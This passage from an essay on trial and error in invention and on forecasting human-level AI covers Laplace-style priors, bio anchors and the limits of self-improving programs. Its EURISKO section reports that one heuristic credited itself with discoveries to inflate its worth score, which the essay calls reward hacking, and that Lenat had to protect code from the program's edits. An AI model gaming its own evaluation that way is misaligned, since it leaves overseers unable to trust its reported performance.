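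Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory had planned a similar gun for plutonium. In 1944 they measured the plutonium that reactors were producing and found that it gave off too many neutrons of its own. The chain reaction would start before the two pieces came together properly, and the bomb would mostly blow itself apart. This was a failed attempt, but they found the failure through measurement and calculation and abandoned the design without building a complete bomb.

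The replacement design, implosion, used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. It worked on its first full test, on 16 July 1945, because the failures had already happened in the parts. According to the laboratory's official history, about 20,000 explosive castings good enough for test firing were produced in 18 months, and many more were rejected.

Two days before the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb, a rehearsal with real explosives but no plutonium seemed to show that the bomb would fail. The physicist Hans Bethe spent the night checking the theory behind the measurement and found that even a perfect implosion would have produced the same reading.

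### Fusion

Controlled fusion, the attempt to get useful energy by joining light atomic nuclei, has the longest record here. Serious work on machines began around 1951. In early 1958 British scientists announced that their machine ZETA had probably produced fusion, based on neutrons they had detected. Within months they found that the neutrons had another source. Another machine, the Joint European Torus (JET), ran from 1983 to 2023. Its operators fired it 105,842 times, and either each firing or the whole machine can count as one attempt.

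In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers put into the fuel target, 3.15 megajoules against 2.05. The facility's scientists had expected this result by 2012, based on simulations. The lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid to produce it, and fusion still doesn't supply power to any grid.

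### Why some records are short

| Case | Unit of attempt | Number | Time per attempt | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's lamp, 1878–80 | One experimental lamp | Probably hundreds, with no exact count | Minutes to many hours for the life test | Hours of steady light, high resistance |
| BASF's ammonia catalyst, 1909–12 | One test in a small reactor | About 6,500 | About seven tests finished per day | Ammonia produced, life of the catalyst |
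| Wrights' wind tunnel, 1901 | One model wing | More than 200 | Three or four wings per day | Lift and drag |
| Langley's piloted aircraft, 1903 | One launch | 2, both failed | Two months between launches | Sustained flight |
| Falcon 1, 2006–08 | One launch | 4, of which three failed | Eight weeks to 16 months between launches | Reaching orbit |
| Starship, 2023–November 2026 | One flight of the whole rocket | 15, of which none, ten or all succeeded, depending on the measure | About three months between flights | Catching both stages (none), the common count (ten) or clearing the pad (all) |
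| Plutonium bomb, 1945 | One nuclear explosion | 1 test, successful | About a year from the change of design | Explosive energy |
| Uranium bomb, 1945 | One nuclear explosion | No full test before use | Not applicable | Explosive energy |
| Fusion, since 1951 | One machine, or one firing of it | Many machines; 105,842 firings at JET alone | Years per machine, often minutes between firings | Energy out divided by energy in |

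The numbers in the third column are not comparable because they count different kinds of test. The Wrights tested two hundred wings in a wind tunnel and could reject several in a morning, while Langley launched a full-size aircraft over a river twice. Inventors who made few full-scale attempts had usually made many smaller ones first. Langley had also tested many models, but they couldn't show whether the structure would hold at full size.

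Theory shortened the search most when it was accurate enough to rule out whole designs. Physicists could reject the plutonium gun by calculation, and Edison calculated what resistance to look for. Mittasch had no such theory and relied on quick tests instead. Fusion scientists had plenty of theory, but the National Ignition Facility was delayed ten years because its simulations were wrong and only the real experiment could check them.

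The number of failures also depends on whether engineers can work on the parts separately, as they could at BASF. A rocket has thousands of parts that must all work within the same few minutes, and some faults, like Falcon 1's lingering thrust, appear only in flight. The same interdependence between parts slows improvement in the design-complexity model.

A clear measure helps at every stage. Everyone can agree whether a rocket reached orbit. The ZETA team's measure, a count of neutrons, was less clear because something other than fusion could also produce them.

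### After the first success

Engineers keep learning after an invention works, and much of that learning happens in factories. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the engineer Theodore Wright, who wasn't related to the brothers, reported that the labour needed for an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. The general rule, now called Wright's law, is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

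where C(n) is the cost of unit number n and b sets the speed of learning. For a 20% fall per doubling, b is 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The hundredth takes about 23,000. Each further saving of 20% requires as much production as everything that came before it.

Edison's lamps fit this pattern well. In the Dyer and Martin biography, he recalls that a new factory made twenty or thirty thousand lamps in its first year, at about $1.10 each, and that the cost eventually fell to 22 cents. If cost falls 20% with each doubling, a fivefold fall takes 7.2 doublings, which would bring production from 25,000 lamps to about 3.7 million. Edison said that lamps were being made "by the million" by the time they cost 22 cents. He recalled these figures in old age, so this is only a rough check.

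One of Edison's big savings came from replacing the skilled workers who sealed filaments into the glass. He built one machine, then a second that worked well, then a third that ordinary labourers could operate. Production doesn't lower costs by itself, so the attempts that mattered were these machines and the factory's thousands of experiments. The number of lamps sold is only an indirect measure of those attempts.

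Cumulative production may not be the right stand-in for trial and error. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared several rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, did best, but a rule based only on time did almost as well. Production of most of these technologies had grown exponentially, so the two rules made nearly the same predictions.

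### What engineers learn from failure

In *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), the engineer Henry Petroski treats each design as a hypothesis that the structure will hold. A collapse refutes the hypothesis and often reveals why it was wrong. Designers learn less from success, because a bridge that stands may be strong enough for the reasons its designer gave, or it may just not have been exposed yet to a wind that would bring it down. A long run of successes also tempts designers to make structures lighter and cheaper until they pass a limit nobody knew about.

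His best example is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. During the 1930s engineers built suspension bridges with shallower and shallower decks, and each bridge that stood seemed to justify the next. They treated wind mainly as a steady sideways push. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a moderate gale twisted its deck until it broke apart.

Petroski also popularised Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker's observation that major bridge disasters came about thirty years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970. Five disasters picked from a long history are weak evidence for a cycle. The proposed mechanism is more convincing than the interval because it requires only that people trust a method beyond the range in which they have tested it.

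Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, was more interested in how engineers avoid disasters. *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) describes design as variation and selection, in which people increasingly replace real trials with substitutes such as calculations and tests on models. In one of his cases, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926, changing the shape a little at a time and measuring the effect. They had no theory that could predict the results accurately, but designers could use their charts to choose a propeller nobody had tested.

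In work of this kind, it hardly makes sense to call an attempt a failure, because even an inefficient propeller adds a point to the chart, as a bad wing did in the Wrights' tunnel. By the strict definition, nearly all of those 200 wings were failures, since the brothers didn't keep them, but the measurements proved more useful than the best single wing.

Vincenti also shows that engineers may have to invent a way to evaluate their designs. Pilots knew whether an aircraft was pleasant to fly, but designers couldn't specify what made it so, even when they built a better one. American engineers took about 25 years, until 1943, to turn pilots' opinions into measurable requirements, such as how hard a pilot must pull on the stick to turn more tightly.

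### How far the comparison with AI goes

Anyone applying these records to AI has to allow for selection bias, because historians mostly write about inventions that worked. Suppose each launch by a new rocket company has a 30% chance of success. With unlimited money, a company would average 2.3 failures before its first success. If each company could afford only four launches, 24% would go out of business without a success, and the rest would average 1.1 failures before their first. A historian who studied only the survivors would underestimate the average number of failures by about half. SpaceX came within one launch of joining the companies that never succeeded, and few people remember Beal Aerospace, which closed in 2000 without launching a rocket.

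Legends exaggerate the number of failures, as they did with Edison. Histories tend to leave out earlier failures because they start the count with the team that succeeded. According to American Heritage, inventors had been trying to make incandescent lamps since 1820, and Edison could study their patents. His year of failure followed almost sixty years of failures by others. These errors don't cancel out, and no one knows how large they are, so a typical number of failures per invention would mean very little.

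The features of each case are more useful than the counts. Everyday AI research is much like Mittasch's search, in that researchers run many quick tests with only a partial theory of why some succeed. AIDE² tried about 12 rewrites a day, which is close to BASF's rate of seven catalysts a day. A computer run also costs far less than a rocket, and a company can add computers more easily than launch pads.

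Like the Wrights, researchers also test ideas on small models before using them in large ones. This is partly justified, because curves fitted to small training runs predict fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text. They predict much less well which new abilities or faults it will have, so small models may mislead researchers about large ones, as they misled Langley. Training a leading model is more like launching a rocket, because it happens rarely, costs a great deal, and requires many changes to work together for the first time. Petroski's warning applies here too, since a series of successful models doesn't show how close the method is to its limit.

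The atomic bomb is the worst guide to how many failures human-level AI will take, because its designers could calculate beforehand roughly what a full-scale device would do. Nobody can yet calculate from an AI system's design whether it will reach human level, so success at the first serious attempt would depend much more on luck than the bomb's success did in 1945.

Fusion is a better warning about how long a hard problem can stay unsolved, but AI has the great advantage of earning money before it reaches its goal. A fusion machine that falls short produces nothing to sell, whereas people pay for AI systems that are well below human level, as they paid for Edison's early lamps. Those sales help fund the next attempts. The Falcon 1 rocket program nearly ended for lack of such income.

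Human-level AI also has no test of success as definite as reaching orbit. Evaluations of it are closer to the pilots' opinions that Vincenti described, and developers who use different definitions could disagree for years about which attempt succeeded.

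## Forecasting human-level AI from past failures

Forecasters can use AI research's own record of failure, even though the history of invention gives no typical number of failures before success. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and by the end of 2025 they had gone 70 years without succeeding. Forecasters can turn that record into a probability by treating each year as a trial that either produces human-level AI or fails. Each trial covers many attempts, because researchers test thousands of ideas in a year.

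### Laplace's rule

The method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial p is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

The forecast follows from an argument about random numbers. We draw p at random between 0 and 1, then draw another such number for each trial. A trial succeeds if its number is below p, which happens with probability p.

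1. If n trials all fail, p is the smallest of n + 1 random numbers. Each of them is equally likely to be the smallest, so this has probability 1/(n + 1).
2. By the same reasoning, n + m trials all fail with probability 1/(n + m + 1).
3. Once n trials have failed, the chance that the next m fail too is the second probability divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).
4. The chance that at least one of the next m succeeds is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

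For a single trial (m = 1) this is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The argument is nearly the same as for blind search, where attempt n sets a record with probability 1/n.

After 70 failed years, the rule gives a 1/72 (1.4%) chance of success in the next year and a 10/81 (12%) chance within the next ten. Counting in months, with 840 past failures and 120 further trials, barely changes the ten-year figure, which becomes 12.5%.

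### A lower starting point

Laplace's rule gives absurd results at the beginning of a project. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) illustrates the problem with a new building. Someone who knows only that it has stood for a month might guess that it will stand for about another month, but people know before a building goes up that most last much longer.

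Davidson's study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI research each year and that AGI hasn't arrived.

His main change is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, f. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

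1/(1/f + n)

and the chance that at least one of the next m succeeds is

m/(1/f + n + m − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice of f for yearly trials was 1/300. With that value, after 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, and the chance within the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

A forecaster who starts at 1/300 is in the same position as one who followed Laplace's rule and had already seen 298 failures. Seventy more don't change the forecast much. For someone who started out optimistic, the same 70 years matter a great deal:

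| First-trial probability | Median wait expected in 1956 | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Past failures are a good reason not to be confident that AGI is about to arrive, but they are only weak evidence that it is very far away. They would justify putting the chance of AGI in the next ten years at 1% only for someone who thought in 1956 that it would probably take many centuries.

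The choice of f therefore needs other support. Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years. Because such a list favours successes, he assumed only a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to an f of 1/300. Famous mathematical conjectures gave a rate of about 1/170 per year. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare enough to suggest an f below 1/130. He also didn't want the method to predict an implausible number of breakthroughs in other fields, which suggested keeping f below 1/100.

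None of these comparisons is a close match, and Davidson calls all of his arguments for f "fairly weak". He prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100 and thinks reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. In the table, the ten-year chance at the top of his range is about six times the chance at the bottom.

His other settings, such as how strongly each failure counts, matter less. If f is 1/100, fifty failures lower the chance for the next year to 1/150 under the formula above. If each failure counts double, which he also considered reasonable, the chance falls to 1/200.

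The starting date can matter more, particularly for an optimist. Starting the count in 2000, when a computer about as powerful as a human brain first became affordable for a very large project, leaves far fewer failures. One could also start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so Davidson weighted each year by the amount of progress made in it, and everything before 1956 came to between 139 and 220 modern years. With equal weights, the 5000 BC start would add almost 7,000 failed years and make near-term AGI look nearly impossible.

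### Years, researchers and computers

Counting each calendar year as one trial suits AI research poorly, because it gives the handful of people working in 1957 the same weight as the whole industry in 2025. Davidson's alternative is to count a trial each time the total research effort so far rises by 1%, so going from 100 researcher-years to 101 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 10,100. This assumes that research has diminishing returns, as blind search does.

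If each 1% rise in total effort is a trial, a year in which the total doubles contains about 70 trials, because 1.01^70 is about 2. That is as many as there are between 1956 and 2025 under the calendar method. The chance of success on each trial must therefore be much lower than 1/300, or the forecaster would be treating a 1% rise in effort as equivalent to a whole year's work.

Davidson set that chance by comparing AI with research in general. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which makes 4.2 trials a year. He estimated growth in AI at about 11% a year, which makes 10.5 trials, or about two and a half times as many.

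The 70 failed years therefore count as 174, which lowers the forecast, but the next ten years count as 25, which raises it by more. If growth stays at 11% and f is still 1/300 per ordinary year, the chance of success in the next ten calendar years is about 5% instead of 2.6%.

Davidson also tried a version in which a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. That amount has grown far faster than the number of researchers, so each year contains many more trials. To convert between research and computation, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. This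 version gave the highest estimates, but its conversion rate is based on only one image-recognition test.

These are the chances of AGI by 2036 that he published in March 2021:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest project | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

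The combined estimates also include some probability that AGI is impossible. Davidson combined the versions by giving each a starting weight, chosen by intuition, and then reducing the weight of those that had assigned the highest probability to AGI before 2020.

### Natural selection as a search

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, tried to estimate the size of the whole search instead of counting failures so far. Her 2020 draft report forecast transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by estimating how much computation it would take to train. She used six comparisons with biology (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023). The evolution anchor gives the highest estimate, because it adds up the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals, from the first ones with neurons to modern humans.

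*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra’s calculation. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

1. Most animals with neurons have been tiny, so take the average ancestor to be like a nematode worm, whose nervous system does about 10⁴ FLOP per second.
2. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, so together they did about 10²⁵ FLOP per second.
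3. This went on for around a billion years, or very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. The total is 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

On the same assumptions, the brains of all seven billion humans together do slightly less computation than the worms. Davidson uses an estimate that one human brain does around 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest project of 2020 in his study, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

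The evolution anchor is appealing because natural selection is a trial-and-error search that is known to have produced human intelligence. Engineers can pursue intelligence deliberately, whereas natural selection had no foresight or goal, so 10⁴¹ FLOP looks like a cautious upper limit on the computation they would need.

Turning the amount of computation into a date takes further assumptions. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists Cotra's assumptions that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computation halves every two and a half. Cotra also assumes that spending on the largest project reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of US economic output. The post calculates that together these changes increase the effective computation available by a factor of about 10¹³ over thirty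 years. Starting from GPT-3, that gives the equivalent of 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than the amount needed.

Davidson also used the evolution anchor in his own model, which allows AGI to arrive before computation reaches the anchor. He counted each 1% increase in computation as a trial, starting at 10²¹ FLOP, which is enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks of debugging. He assumed a 50% chance of AGI by 10⁴¹ FLOP. Each tenfold increase contains about 231 trials, so the twenty tenfold increases between those amounts contain about 4,600, and f is about 1/4,600. If computation became a hundred times cheaper by 2036, the chance of AGI by then would be 13% if the largest project spent $100 million and 22% if it spent a thousand times as much, $100 billion.

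Some critics think the evolution anchor is too high, and others think it is too low. Sempere argues that 10⁴¹ may be too low because it counts only what happens inside nervous systems. Anyone who repeated evolution on a computer would also have to simulate some of the animals' environment, such as food, predators and weather.

A selection effect also applies here, as with the surviving rocket companies. Only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to estimate how much computation that took. If most planets with worms never evolve intelligence, evolution typically needs far more computation to produce it than it did on Earth.

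A more basic objection is that the two processes have too little in common for either to be evidence about the other. In a passage on the wiki page *Moore's Law*, the blogger Scott Alexander contrasts scientists in laboratories with "nematodes getting eaten by other nematodes". This objection is persuasive against using 10⁴¹ as a best guess. It is weaker against using 10⁴¹ as an upper limit, which only requires that engineers search at least as efficiently as natural selection, though a limit that high rules out very little.

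Cotra didn't rely on evolution alone, and she was open about the uncertainty. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that her model's estimate of the computation required spans about 22 orders of magnitude. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, credits her report with predicting the AI boom and recognising how much larger models would improve, neither of which depended on the number of worms.

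### What a count of failures leaves out

Davidson's formula gives every trial the same chance of success, so AGI was as likely to arrive in 1957 as in any later year, even though early researchers lacked nearly everything they needed. He tested how much this matters with models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. In these models, the chance of success starts near zero, rises for decades and slowly declines. When he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, his yearly-trials estimate for 2036 rose only modestly, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

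The change is modest because the forecaster in isolation never learns how many of the achievements are still missing. Knowing that can change the forecast far more than another decade of failures. If the forecaster applied Laplace's rule to each missing achievement separately, the chance of finishing between 2020 and 2036 would be 20% with one missing. If the achievements don't depend on each other, it would be 4% with two missing and 0.8% with three.

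The method's greatest weakness is that it ignores partial success. It counts an AI system that does nine tenths of what people can do as a failure, the same as one that does nothing. Forecasters can learn little from a record that treats the two alike.

The years after Davidson published show how badly forecasting from past failures can go wrong. He calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. It hadn't arrived, so his method called for the lower estimate. But over those same years AI went from GPT-3 to agents that write software and run experiments, and almost nobody who watched this concluded that human-level AI had become less likely by 2036.

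Davidson deliberately left out this kind of evidence. He offered his numbers as a starting point for people to adjust, and warned that they would be less useful to those with strong direct evidence. Leaving the adjustment to them was reasonable in 2021, when it was harder to say how far AI was from human level. The direct evidence has since improved so much that the starting point hardly matters.

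The evaluation organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these measurements to build a model that forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date from late 2029 to mid 2028 after three months of new evidence. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's dates slightly earlier again. By contrast, another failed year lowers the chance for the following year in Davidson's formula from 1/370 to 1/371.

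An automated coder would still fall short of human-level AI, and getting from one to the other depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Extrapolating from measured tasks can also mislead, because a trend in coding may not hold for work that is harder to test. But forecasters can check these assumptions every few months, which they can't do with f, because it describes what someone should have believed in 1956.

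### The June 2026 panel

Forecasters who can use any evidence expect human-level AI much sooner than a count of past failures suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting events). It defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

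The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a quarter of the probability before about 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. From the end of 2025, Davidson's formula with f = 1/300 gives 4% and 6% for those dates, and Laplace's rule gives 16% and 26%. With yearly trials counted from 1956, even an f close to 1 gives at most about 26% by 2050, so the panel must have based its forecast on something other than the number of failed years.

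The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what AI will be able to do. This kind of wording has caused trouble before. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for correcting its account of an earlier, similarly framed question.

There is some evidence that the panel's dates are too late. When the survey began, AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, METR's published results had risen by most of what the experts expected for the year. However, software is only one of the occupations in the panel's definition, and the date depends on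 the slowest of them.

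## Whether a program can improve itself without outside tests

From the beginning, researchers have wanted AI to improve itself. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that writing an adult mind by hand would take sixty programmers fifty years, and suggested writing a child's mind and teaching it the rest. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop listed self-improvement among its seven topics. Over the next fifty years, every self-improving program got better for a while and then stopped.

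If a program could improve itself purely by thinking, Kelly's objection would not apply to AI and the number of failed attempts would hardly matter. The evidence on whether this is possible includes the early programs and several arguments that it is not.

### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Some researchers concluded from past failures that no machine can keep improving itself without limit, and they called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, agreed that many programs had stopped improving, but asked whether every possible program must.

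Hall compared learning with computation. A pocket calculator can do only a few kinds of sums, but any computer above a fairly low threshold of design can run any program, given enough time and memory. He asked whether learning has a similar threshold, above which a program can improve itself indefinitely. If so, fifty years of failures below the threshold are weak evidence about what happens above it.

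There are good reasons to doubt that a program can improve itself without outside tests. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. People learn quickly as children and then level off. Earlier AI programs either learned from experience in one narrow area or covered many areas but improved only when somebody programmed them. In theory, too, a learner can't generalise unless it favours some explanations over others before it sees any data. Strong preferences speed up learning but limit it to subjects that suit them, while weak preferences make it too slow to be useful.

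Hall replied mainly by pointing to the scientific community. A single scientist may be stuck with the wrong assumptions, but others start from different ones, and science as a whole has replaced its basic theories several times with no apparent limit. He argued that if a machine can match one scientist, a large group of such machines could match the community. He thought any takeoff would be slower than some people feared, because it would need many AI systems at the level of research scientists.

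This is a good answer to the argument about preferences, but scientists test their theories against the world. They gave up Newton's theory of gravity because Einstein's fitted their measurements better. So science, Hall's best example of open-ended learning, relies on outside tests throughout. He was right that past failures didn't settle the matter, but he was badly wrong to expect the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers.

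### EURISKO

The most famous of the early programs is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1976. It grew out of his Automated Mathematician (AM), which started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to look for examples of any new concept. AM worked by editing short pieces of code, and it got as far as arithmetic and prime numbers. Then it began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

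Lenat thought AM had outgrown its heuristics, which he had written for sets rather than numbers. He therefore let EURISKO revise heuristics in the same way as any other concept. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, gives an example:

1. A heuristic known as H12 had worked many times, so another heuristic suggested making it more general.
2. EURISKO replaced an AND in H12's conditions with an OR, so that H12 would seem relevant more often.
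3. The new version was no more useful than the old one, and EURISKO deleted it.
4. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and kept records of how well they worked. One that survived said never to replace AND with OR in such conditions.

This is a small but real case of a program changing how it makes changes, and it took years to achieve. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, admit that learning new heuristics was much harder than they had expected. At first the main parts of a heuristic were blocks of code about 60 lines long, and nearly every edit broke them. Lenat gradually divided the heuristics into parts of about three lines each, and a high percentage of the edits then worked. The design-complexity model explains why, since a change is more likely to succeed if it disturbs fewer other parts.

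EURISKO was most successful at Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Most players built about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. After some 10,000 simulated battles, EURISKO produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the American championship in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat looked through the results every morning, removed bad heuristics and rewarded good ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

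The battles tested each fleet under rules that EURISKO couldn't change. They were a good test of how to win at Traveller but not of naval strategy. For instance, the rules said that a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

The program's judgement of its own heuristics was easier to fool. Each heuristic had a score for its worth, and H59, one of the first that EURISKO wrote, soon had 999 out of 1,000. Lenat found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is now called reward hacking. EURISKO could have edited any rule added to prevent it, so Lenat had to put some of the code where the program couldn't change it.

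EURISKO also did worst where it had the most freedom. When it modified the code that controlled its own operation, it always introduced a bug. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, but it discovered no powerful new heuristics for the subject. Lenat thought the program needed a suitable language for each new field, and it was slow to invent one. He later turned to Cyc, a project to give computers a large stock of common-sense knowledge.

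It is hard to say how much of EURISKO's success was Lenat's. His own estimate is the main evidence, and Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox write on LessWrong that the code became available only after he died in 2023.

In 1984, Mike Perry tested the feedback loop more directly with a simpler program, written for a doctoral project. The program adjusted a copy of itself and measured how well the copy solved problems such as finding a short route between many cities. The improved copy then took over making the adjustments. In theory, each version should have been better at making improvements than the last, but after two or three rounds the program found no further improvements. Having a test wasn't enough, because a program must also be able to propose changes that pass it.

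### Proof instead of trial

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, is the purest attempt to do without trial and error. It changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and the goal it should pursue.
2. While the rest of the program does its ordinary work, one part searches for proofs.
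3. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular new version now would achieve more of the goal, on average, than continuing to search.
4. If it finds one, it makes the switch. The new version may have a different method of searching for proofs.

The comparison in step 3 rules out a rewrite that brings a quick gain but prevents a much larger one later, provided the axioms cover both gains. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) calls the Gödel machine the strictest mathematical form of RSI.

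The search is the obvious difficulty. A 300-bit program is about as long as 37 typed characters, but there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) such programs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a machine can't go through them one by one. There is also no general shortcut, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it solves a given problem. The theorem does allow proofs about particular programs, and a machine good at mathematics could concentrate on promising ones.

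But even a perfect theorem prover would need the right axioms. A programmer can prove that a new sorting routine always sorts correctly, but nobody has axioms from which to prove that a change to a neural network will make it a better doctor or scientist. That depends on facts about patients, diseases and the rest of the world, which people have to learn by observation. If the axioms are wrong about those facts, the machine can prove that a change is useful and still get worse. The Gödel machine therefore still needs evidence at the beginning, when its axioms are chosen.

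The machine also has trouble verifying a successor that will act on whatever it proves. Ideally, the machine would prove before switching that the successor's proofs lead only to true conclusions. Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that Löb's theorem prevents this, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. Since the machine can't prove this about its own reasoning, it can't prove it about a successor that reasons in the same way.

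Practical systems no longer require proof that a change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues note that even the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after the Gödel machine, runs each modified version on benchmarks and relies on the scores.

### Making something more complex than oneself

An old objection holds that self-improvement is impossible however clever the program is. It runs like this:

1. Everything a program produces follows from its own code.
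2. So it can't produce a program more complex than itself.
3. A more intelligent program would have to be more complex.
4. So no program can design a more intelligent one.

The second step is nearly true in one precise sense. Let the complexity of a program be the length of the shortest description that would let a computer reproduce it. Suppose that a first program writes a second, the second writes a third, and so on, with no information from outside. Anyone who has the first program can reproduce the nth by letting the process run, and needs to know only when to stop. Writing down the number n takes about log₂ n bits, so

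complexity of program n ≤ complexity of program 1 + log₂ n + a constant, approximately

A program that improves itself without outside tests can add at most about 20 bits of information in a million generations and about 30 in a billion. Yampolskiy reports a proof of such a limit by Matt Mahoney and infers that the process could gain very little knowledge.

That inference depends on the third step, which is false for this kind of complexity because the length of a description doesn't measure ability. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random play, trained by playing against itself, and became stronger than the best chess programs of its time. The computation done in training improved its play enormously but barely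 raised its complexity, because the rules, the training code and the random numbers it used are in principle enough to reproduce the trained player.

The first step is false for any program that receives information from outside, including the result of an experiment. Evolution is the usual counterexample to the whole argument. Simple organisms have had much more complex descendants, although nothing in the process understood or designed them. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, thought that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. He never defined complexity precisely, so we can't use his threshold to tell whether a particular AI system has passed it.

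Hall noticed that evolution faces the same problem as AM. As organisms get more complex, there are more ways to change them and most are harmful, so evolution should have stalled at single cells. Since it didn't, he inferred that evolution has some way of keeping the search manageable, which programmers might copy. This is plausible, though an enormous number of trials may also help explain it. In any case, evolution isn't a closed loop, because every organism had to survive in a real environment.

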